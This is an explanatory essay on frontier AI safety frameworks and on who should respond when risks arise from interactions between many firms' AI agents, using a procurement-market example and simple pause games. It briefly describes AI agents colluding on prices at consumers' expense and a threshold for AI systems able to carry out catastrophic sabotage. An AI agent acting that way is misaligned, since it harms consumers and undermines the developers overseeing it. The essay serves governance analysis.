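# Who must act when a risk trigger fires on the interactions of many firms' AI agents

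## If-then commitments and triggers based on agent interactions

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds advanced AI systems sets out which danger signs it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds one. Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are pledges to take a stated protective step if a stated danger sign appears. The trigger is the measurement or event that sets off the duty to respond. Companies have so far written their triggers about their own models. But AI agents from different companies can trade and negotiate with one another, and those dealings could do harm even when every model involved passes its tests. It is unclear whose commitment, if any, would then apply.

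An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It might read a web page, send a message, run some code, look at the result and choose its next action. For example, a program that is told to buy forty office chairs under a price ceiling, and then collects quotes, negotiates and pays, is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about chairs is not.

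The organisations behind an agent have different powers. The developer trains the model and can retrain or withdraw it. The deployer, such as a hospital that uses an agent for purchasing, puts the agent to work and can switch it off or narrow what it may do. The infrastructure operator runs the marketplace, registry, protocol or host through which agents interact. It may see traffic between agents of different origins, and can slow or block that traffic. One company can hold several of these roles. Developers write the safety frameworks.

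### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them to a general audience in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. His formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If Y is not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until it is. The idea appealed to Karnofsky partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a pledge. People who think the danger is far off will expect the pledge to require little of them beyond testing.

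Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of this kind. A developer with such a model may deploy it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get the advice, and must keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. In practice, he adds, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

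A developer needs an evaluation to know whether a model is near the tripwire. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with the model and basic equipment could build the weapon, but nobody can run it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes more practical substitutes. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or a human expert can play the part of a future model over chat to show at which steps advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were sets of chemistry and biology questions that were easier than the real task, on the reasoning that a model that failed them would fail the real task too. A good score on an easy test is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer by starting its safeguards when results suggest that the tripwire is close. Results can also mislead, because poor prompting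 can hide a capability and memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is.

The threshold, the evaluation, the safeguard and the pause all concern one developer's model. This suits weapons advice well because the developer holds the weights, can run the tests, and can prevent access to the advice by withholding the model, at least until someone else offers a similar one.

### The frameworks in force

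Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks by late 2025. METR, a research organisation that introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. All twelve include deployment safeguards, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

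Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for the areas it tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches "Critical" when it opens a qualitatively new route without ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance that kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The framework's wording may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

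The Critical trigger has already fired once. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. The same company tested the model, judged the result and had to respond.

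Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities it would need to do so. As of version 3.0, the levels covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that in September 2026 Google added "tracked" tiers below its Critical Capability Levels for weapons and misalignment. A month later, the company assessed its newest model against both kinds of level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, in its summary, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

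Anthropic has revised its framework most often, with four updates between April and July 2026 alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- models that can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
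- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later;
- models that automate or dramatically accelerate research in sensitive fields, for now AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan in one column and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry in another. It does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Its original 2023 policy was closer to Karnofsky's model. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed in that policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, but it rewrote this pledge in February 2026.

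### Anthropic's clause on automated research

The fourth of these thresholds shows what a trigger looks like in detail, and Anthropic has recently declared that it has met it.

Anthropic looks for either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to steepen further. Doubling means two years of progress in one year, which is a high bar because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example,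 a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9, while a year at double the rate brings 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic's own specialists also assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final determination, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the policy's other oversight body. If a report covers a model past this threshold and the public version has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller text and comment on it, but the reviewer has no vote.

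The duty to respond falls on Anthropic as well. Its plan includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical development work that AI searches for trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also promises that its internal testers will come to find more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty do. The plan doesn't include an unconditional pause, but Anthropic must publish the results, with outside review.

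On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

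Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The timing does not prove that the clause caused the pause, since Anthropic (2026) had said in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

So even when a single company writes the trigger, holds all the data and has the power to act, whether the trigger has fired can be a matter of judgment. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that this threshold has been hard to make measurable, though the company at least knows whose job it is to decide.

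### Triggers on what agents do together

An interaction-level trigger depends on what many agents do together, not on the capability or conduct of one model. A capability trigger fires when a model *m* has a score *c*(*m*) above some threshold. For an interaction-level trigger, the condition is that a quantity *R*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) passes a limit, where *xᵢ* is everything that firm *i*'s agents do. No firm can work out *R* from its own agents' actions alone.

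Anthropic's current policy has no trigger based on interactions between different firms' agents. The closest passage, on "ecosystem analysis", applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk industry-wide and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. Anthropic must then also report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This condition concerns the total risk from many developers' systems, which could be high even if their agents never interacted. When it is met, Anthropic must report more and may need higher-level approval, but the condition doesn't trigger any safeguards.

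The evidence for the other companies is less direct. METR's list of the threat models in all twelve policies includes loss of control, advanced autonomy and misalignment, but not harm that arises among many firms' agents. A framework could still mention such harm in passing elsewhere, and the list predates the 2026 revisions. Later documents follow the same pattern, though. Google assesses Argon as a single model, one risk area at a time. OpenAI organized its November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, by the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to release.

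The rules that governments have started to write are similar. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for risk tiers defined by model capabilities. It also allows "other suitable metrics", which might let a company propose a measure of interactions.

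The discussion from here on uses an invented example. Five firms, A to E, each develop a model and supply one fifth of the agents that trade in an online procurement market. The deployers are hospitals and manufacturers that use the agents to buy supplies. The infrastructure operator is a separate company that runs the marketplace. All five firms tested their agents, and all the agents passed. Among other things, the tests confirmed that when a supplier fails to deliver, the agent cancels within seconds and orders from the next cheapest source, as a sensible buyer would want.

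This causes trouble when thousands of agents do it at once. If one supplier fails, the agents rush to the next cheapest, which runs out of stock and fails too, so they move on to another. The operator tracks this with *r*, the average number of further orders that fail because one order failed. If *r* stays constant along the chain and below 1, one initial failure leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) failed orders in total, including the first. That total is two at *r* = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. At 1, the cascade no longer dies out. The five firms and the operator have agreed on a limit of 0.8, and one morning the operator measures *r* at 0.85.

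The numbers in this example are made up, and failed orders for gloves and ball bearings are a much milder harm than the catastrophes in the real frameworks, but the example shows the structure of the problem. Each of the five firms can retest its own model under its own framework and correctly find that the model has crossed no threshold. The firms' agreement sets what to measure and where the limit lies, but not who must act at 0.85 or what they must do.

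## The argument that no developer can answer the trigger alone

With *r* at 0.85, firm A could act alone by making its agents cancel more slowly or by taking them out of the market. Since 2025, several research groups have given reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Their combined argument is that an if-then commitment assumes that the party making it controls the source of the danger. When harm comes from interactions among many parties' agents, each developer controls only part of the source, so the harm may continue even after one developer acts.

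### The premises

The assumption that the developer has control is easy to overlook because it usually holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by over 30 countries, illustrates if-then commitments with the same kind of weapons case as Karnofsky's primer. In that case, the developer can take every promised step on its own.

Harm from interactions is different because it isn't a property of any one agent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that evaluations of a single model cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. The cascade in the procurement market fits this definition because *r* depends on how many agents rush to the same supplier at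 once. Bisconti and colleagues also hypothesise that even perfectly aligned models can fail together once feedback, the shape of the network and collective incentives dominate their behaviour. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave experiments for later, so the paper is a better guide to what such a risk would look like than to how often one will occur.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) groups failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, while those with different goals can come into conflict even if each one serves its owner faithfully. In markets, where customers rely on sellers to compete, agents can collude. The procurement cascade is closest to conflict, since the hospitals are all after the same gloves. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers nonetheless build and test their systems in isolation,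 but add that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged.

Of the possible responses, pausing training would delay A's next model, but the agents that already buy for hospitals would carry on as before, so *r* would not change. A safeguard would do more, but if A made its agents wait ten minutes before reordering, the other four fifths of the agents in the market would still cancel and reorder within seconds. Withdrawing the model would remove A's agents, but the hospitals would still need gloves, and some would switch to agents from B or C that behave in the same way.

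A's response may be enough even if it removes only part of the source, because the operator only needs *r* to fall from 0.85 to 0.8. If *r* were proportional to the number of agents that reorder at once, A's safeguard alone would bring it down to 0.68. The premises therefore show only that a developer cannot count on its own response to remove the danger, though in some markets it might.

### Where an organisation's reach ends

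*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* gives the fullest recent account of who can act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department. It is dated 10 August 2026 and carries the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute. They sort deployments of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. With each successive tier, a deployer loses more of its "unilateral reach", which is roughly the power to oversee and correct the whole system by itself.

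Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when a company's help-desk agents sort IT requests and pass them to one another. If a mistake spreads between them, the company can read all the logs, stop every agent and change each one's instructions. An if-then commitment could work here much as it does for a single model. But a company can leave this tier without noticing. If a customer sends their own agent to a service desk designed for humans, the system now includes an agent that the company does not govern.

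Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or reconfigure anyone else's. It also cannot reverse an agreement alone once another firm has acted on it. The procurement market in the example belongs in this tier.

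Reid and colleagues describe a failure that closely resembles its cascade. One insurer or energy retailer cuts its price slightly, and a mass of shopping agents switches to it at once. The surge pushes the price up, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, and the same thing happens again. For most failures in this tier, Reid and colleagues list some controls for the deployer and others for the shared framework. For this one they list only two, both for the infrastructure: a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the market action, and monitoring of the whole population of agents, with automatic pauses or rate limits. This is the pattern the argument predicts, though they call their lists selective, so a deployer may have options that they left out.

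In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on infrastructure that no central authority governs. A deployer can limit what its own agents may do and have them treat every counterparty as untrusted. It can also join voluntary standards, such as those for proving an agent's identity, but it cannot make others join. A single operator also could not stop a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity providers and marketplaces. Several operators would have to halt their platforms and roll back their records together, and Reid and colleagues find that they have no forum for arranging this and no legal protection for doing it. Their report identifies the gaps and leaves it to regulators and legal scholars to decide how to fill them.

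The argument so far concerns deployers, and extending it to developers needs some care. When a vendor runs the model behind an agent, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the deployer as jointly deploying one agent. Yet a developer can have much more reach than any of its customers. A hospital controls its own purchasing agent, whereas firm A can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on its model. Those agents make up a fifth of the market in the example, and the share could be far larger where most deployers buy from the same supplier. The report treats such dependence on one model as a risk because the agents share blind spots, but it also means that a correction by one developer would have a large effect.

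A second reason a single firm's efforts still matter is that many of the failures in the report begin with one agent's mistake, which others then pass on. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A developer can prevent some cascades of this kind by making its own agents more reliable. It can do less this way about the procurement cascade, which starts with a supplier's failure, after which every agent does what its designers intended.

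Much of the analysis of the upper two tiers also concerns future systems. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents, even within their own firms. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still represent the suppliers.

### Three problems in one argument

The argument conflates three problems that can occur separately: the effect problem, the incentive problem and the assignment problem. They are easy to confuse because in each case nobody stops the harm.

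The effect problem is that one firm's response does too little to reduce the harm. The test is whether *r* would fall far enough if A were entirely willing to pause, whatever the consequences for itself. Substitution makes this problem worse when the replacement agents share the fault. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Benchmark errors differ from reordering habits, but the result suggests that a hospital may not escape a flaw by changing supplier. A willing developer may sometimes have no effective response. Hammond and colleagues note that open-source agents may be hard for anyone to curtail after release.

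Nobody can judge the size of this problem without knowing how much of the source each firm controls. Hammond and colleagues point to a proposal by Bommasani and colleagues for "ecosystem graphs", which record the industry's datasets, models and uses and how they depend on each other. With these graphs, firm A could at least see how many of the market's agents run on its model, including those that reach the market through another company's product.

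The incentive problem is that a response would help, but each firm does better by leaving it to others. For example, A's ten-minute wait makes the market calmer for everybody, but when a supplier fails, the next one has run out of stock by the time A's agents reach it because of the delay, and A's customers notice. Reid and colleagues make the same argument about shared resources, such as a reservoir that several firms' agents manage. They argue that voluntary restraint does not work there because firms whose agents take as much water as they can will quickly out-extract a firm whose agents hold back.

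Companies may also have too little incentive to do some of the work that has to happen before any trigger can fire. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication protocols for agents unprompted, because these make agents more useful and bring in revenue. They expect them to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting, and think this may justify some government support. Developers whose agents will interact in the real world may also need to coordinate their safety tests, but each has commercial secrets to protect. Governments could help arrange these tests, for example through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

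Finally, even an effective and cheap response will not happen if it is nobody's job. This assignment problem is mild in the procurement market, where the operator can slow down orders but no agreement requires it to do so at 0.85, and each developer might reasonably assume that it will. An agreement naming the operator would fix this. The problem is severe in an open environment, where there may be nobody to name because no party has authority over all the platforms involved. Even governments may struggle, because the firms, data and infrastructure are spread across many jurisdictions, and Hammond and colleagues observe that international coordination on AI has been slow.

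The law does not reliably fill the gap. Liability often depends on showing that someone who owed a duty of care failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues warn that neither the developer nor the user of an agent may be liable if neither intended the harm or ought to have expected it, and that courts have so far said little about what people ought to expect of AI agents. Even if a court settles which company answers for each agent, it must still divide responsibility for a harm that many agents caused together. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help, because it lets the injured party recover the full loss from any one of those responsible and leaves them to settle the shares among themselves.

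Liability decides who pays, usually long after the event, but someone has to act as soon as a trigger fires. The prospect of paying might persuade a firm to prepare, though Hammond and colleagues expect accountability to become diffuse when many systems take part in a decision. They compare this to the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to step in when other witnesses are present.

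### Two games for the five firms

Two simple games make the difference between these problems clearer. In both, each of the five firms decides once whether to pause its agents' trading or to wait, without knowing what the others will choose. A pause costs a firm 3, mostly in lost business. The numbers are invented and their units arbitrary. The games differ only in how pausing produces a benefit.

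In the linear game, every pause reduces the harm by the same amount, which is worth 2 to each of the five firms, including the one that pauses. If *k* firms pause, then

- a firm that waits gets 2*k*;
- a firm that pauses gets 2*k* − 3.

A developer that pauses alone therefore ends at 2 − 3 = −1, while the other four gain 2 each. If all five pause, each ends at 10 − 3 = 7, which they all prefer to the 0 each gets if nobody pauses.

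In the threshold game, every firm gets a benefit of 10 if at least three of the five pause, and no firm benefits otherwise. Payoffs might work this way if cascades kept spreading through the market until most of its agents had stopped reordering at the same time. The table shows one firm's result in each game, depending on how many of the other four pause.

| Other firms that pause | Linear: this firm waits | Linear: this firm pauses | Threshold: this firm waits | Threshold: this firm pauses |
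|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

In every row of the linear game, the firm does better by 1 if it waits, because its own pause brings it a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3 whatever the others do. So all five wait and get 0, although each would have got 7 if all had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. It arises whenever a pause costs more than it is worth to the firm that pauses (here 3 against 2) but less than it is worth to all the firms together (here 10).

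In the linear game, a single pause produces 10 in benefits at a cost of 3, so the group gains. But four fifths of the benefit goes to firms that did not pause, and the firm that paused gets only 2, less than its cost. A firm with a large enough stake may not face this dilemma. If a pause were worth 4 to firm A because the cascades hurt its customers most, A would pause alone out of self-interest and the other firms would free-ride on it.

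The threshold game is different because a firm's best choice depends on what the others do. An outcome is stable if no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. It is stable for no firm to pause, since a lone pauser would lose 3 and gain nothing. It is also stable for exactly three to pause. Each of the three gets 7 and would get 0 by dropping out, while each of the other two gets 10 and would get 7 by joining. No other number is stable, leaving aside firms that decide by chance. If one or two pause, each loses 3 and would do better by dropping out. If four or five pause, any one of them could drop out and still get the benefit.

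Whether a firm in this game should pause therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If exactly two of the other four pause, it gains 7 by joining them. Otherwise, pausing makes no difference to the outcome and leaves the firm 3 worse off than waiting. Pausing is the better choice if the chance of exactly two others pausing is above 30%. If A thinks that each rival will pause with a probability of one in five, independently of the rest, that chance is only about 15%, so A waits. If its rivals reason in the same way, all five wait, even though each would be better off pausing if exactly two others did.

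This is a coordination problem, and it needs a different remedy from the prisoner's dilemma. In the linear game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, Firm A would prefer to wait even if it were certain that the other four would pause, because it would get 8 instead of 7. A penalty of more than 1 for waiting would change that, whether a contract or a regulator imposed it. So would a binding agreement to pause, which would help its members even if some firms stayed out. If only A and B could hold each other to a pause, each would get 1 instead of 0, though the three firms outside the agreement would get 4 each.

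In the threshold game, the firms may need assurance but not enforcement. If A, B and C each trust the other two to pause, none of them has a reason to back out. The firms still have to agree on which three will pause, which is the assignment problem again. There are ten possible trios, and every firm would rather be one of the two that wait, so they might haggle while *r* rises. Payments could settle the dispute. If D and E each pay 1.8 into a fund that A, B and C share, all five end with 8.2.

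A remedy that works in one game can fail in the other. Suppose a regulator believes that the firms are in the linear game and fines each firm that waits 1.5. If they are really in the threshold game, "nobody pauses" remains stable, because a firm loses 1.5 by waiting but 3 by pausing alone. A fine above 3 would make all five firms pause, though three would be enough. The regulator could also mistake the linear game for the threshold game, publish a list of three firms that are expected to pause, and rely on them to comply. Each firm on the list would then do better by ignoring it.

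Which game is closer to a real market depends on how the harm in that market changes as each firm withdraws. Real firms also differ in size and deal with one another repeatedly, so a firm that waits today may not get the others' help when it needs it later. That can make cooperation easier than either game suggests.

Both games also assume that the firms want the harm to stop, which may not be true of price collusion. Reid and colleagues note that firms whose agents collude usually gain from it, while consumers pay. They cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. These were not language models, but the incentive would be the same. If five firms profit from what their agents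 do together, any firm that pauses loses money and reduces the others' income. Better assurances would not help, because the firms would not want everyone to pause. Only someone outside the group, such as a regulator or a marketplace that needs its customers' trust, would have a reason to respond.

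## The case for each developer acting without waiting for others

Even in a game where a firm does better by waiting, it may have good reasons to respond as soon as the trigger fires. One is that it is responsible for what its own agents do. When a supplier fails, firm A's agents help use up the next supplier's stock because they follow a reordering rule that A chose. The other four firms chose similar rules, but that doesn't reduce A's part in the failed orders.

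A can also act at once. The cascade spreads in seconds, while five companies might need weeks to agree on wording for a joint response that fits all their systems. A firm acting alone can define its step in terms of its own code and teams, as Anthropic did when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). However, a firm that sets its own terms may choose weak ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90.

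A visible first step can change what the others do. In the threshold game, a firm that thinks each rival has a one-in-five chance of pausing will wait, because its chance of completing the group of three is below the 30% it needs. If A pauses first and the others can see it, B needs just one of the remaining three firms to join. The chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 38%, so B should now pause. B might still hold out, hoping that C and D will complete the group instead. In the linear game, A's pause changes nothing, because each firm still does better by 1 if it waits.

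Amodei claims that companies do follow one another in practice. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, he says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Zvi worries that applicants may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's importance. Amodei is also a chief executive describing his own company, and a delay in reordering gloves is unlikely to sway many job-seekers.

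Finally, A can stop if nobody follows. Suppose A starts alone in the threshold game and learns, after a tenth of the full period, whether two others will join for the rest. If A has committed itself to the whole pause, it loses 3 whether or not they join and gains 9 if they do, so the chance of their joining must be at least one in three for the pause to be worthwhile. If A can stop after the trial, it loses only 0.3 when they don't join and has a net gain of 0.9 × 7 − 0.3 = 6 when they do, so a chance of about one in twenty is enough.

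### Alexander and Irving on unilateral pauses

Writers on AI safety argued over a similar question in late 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA is his label for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to his definition, which Zvi quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the position applies to those who take seriously the problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Companies must stop building advanced AI, employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect everyone else to race on.

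Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. In Zvi's summary, Alexander expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C, his name for everything else. Under Plan C, as Vitalik (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful company overtakes them. If those companies stop, or their most worried employees leave, Plan C loses the people it depends on.

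Whether a careful company should stop on its own depends largely on how likely Plan C is to work. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C has more than a 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka replies that it is wild to expect a company to solve alignment on its own with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, a careful company gives up little by stopping. Vitalik objects to the plan itself because he thinks it amounts to racing in practice.

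Geoffrey Irving makes a narrower objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, and that Alexander's conclusions fail against limited or conditional pauses. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its existing teams and offers to adapt the definition with other companies and countries later. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to do the same, the company resumes training.

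This removes part of Alexander's worry, because the company keeps its staff and can re-enter the race. But it still loses some of the lead that Plan C relies on.

The two also disagree about the conditional pledge, a promise to act only if enough others do. Irving reads Alexander as assuming that companies will always agree to such a pledge more readily than to a lone pause. The payoffs in the linear game seem to support Alexander. A firm that pauses alone ends at −1, while a firm that pledges to pause only if the other four do gets at least 0 if they refuse and 7 if they all agree. Any firm willing to pause alone should therefore be willing to make the pledge.

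Irving replies that this ignores the kind of evidence a company would have to act on. Managers can pause just by giving an order, but to keep a conditional pledge they have to interpret ambiguous signs of what other companies are doing and how those companies will respond. For example, a quiet month at B might be a pause or just the gap between two training runs. Irving thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

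His own proposal needs some of the same judgment, since the company must decide whether its pause has influenced anyone. But while the evidence is unclear, that company stays paused until it decides to resume, whereas one that has pledged to pause only with others keeps training.

The option to resume also gives rivals a reason to join, as the linear game shows with only A and B. If A pauses for good, B gets 2 by waiting and 1 by joining, so it waits. If A will resume unless B joins, B gets 1 by joining but 0 once A resumes. The threat is believable because A gets 0 by resuming and −1 by pausing alone. A company that stops regardless of what others do, as SURA demands, gives up this leverage.

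In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends the same sequence for countries. The United States would first pause AI research and development and then negotiate with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Alexander's position after these criticisms is closer to Irving's than the title of his essay suggests. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one. The remaining dispute is whether a careful company should stop before it has an agreement.

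### What carries over to interacting agents

Alexander and Irving debate capability research (building more powerful models), and only some of their points apply to a market of agents.

Alexander's main worry has less force in the procurement market. In a race, the danger depends largely on who first builds the most powerful system, so a careful company that stops may only change who that is. In the procurement market, *r* depends on all the agents together, so A's step removes A's contribution regardless of who has the best model. The worry still applies if A withdraws good agents and careless ones replace them, but A can largely avoid this by slowing its agents down instead of withdrawing them.

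Irving's point about definitions applies well here, because A can define its step in its own software without a standard that suits all five firms. His point about staff also applies, because the engineers who were adding features to A's agents can rewrite the reordering rule instead. A should also find it easier to tell whether the others have followed, since the operator's records could show how quickly each firm's agents reorder, while training runs are hidden from other firms.

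The rule for resuming is harder to transfer. A company that resumes training after a failed pause returns to the race it would have been in anyway, some weeks behind. If A lifts its limits because nobody followed, its agents again add their share to the cascade in the market. That also weakens the case for acting alone, because a firm that accepts responsibility for its agents' harm can hardly threaten to let that harm resume. A could instead keep its limits until the reordering rule is repaired, but it would then have less leverage over B.

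### Clauses that refer to competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to do less when their rivals do less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, covers the frameworks of thirteen organisations, twelve of them companies. At least six companies compare the risk from their own models with that from competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

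| Company | Framework | How it compares itself with others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Could "adjust accordingly" if another model has high or critical capability without "comparable" safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security |
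| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers "the marginal capability uplift" over other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for a "material 'uplift'" beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

The first three companies allow for weaker safeguards or security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make a less direct comparison, in which a rival's release could mean that a new model adds too little danger to cross the threshold. OpenAI requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, that OpenAI remain more protective than the other developer, and that it acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic said it would also press for regulation in the United States. Its original 2023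 policy had allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government.

Three of the six companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but under version 3.4 it can still argue that its systems add little to an industry-wide risk, if it reports the comparison. OpenAI's clause comes from version 2 of its framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026. Google revised its framework again in September 2026. It had already dropped a broader statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

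Williams and colleagues accept that it is intuitive to think a company's safeguards may achieve little if someone who wants weapons advice can already get it from a rival's unguarded model. But to rely on this, the company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

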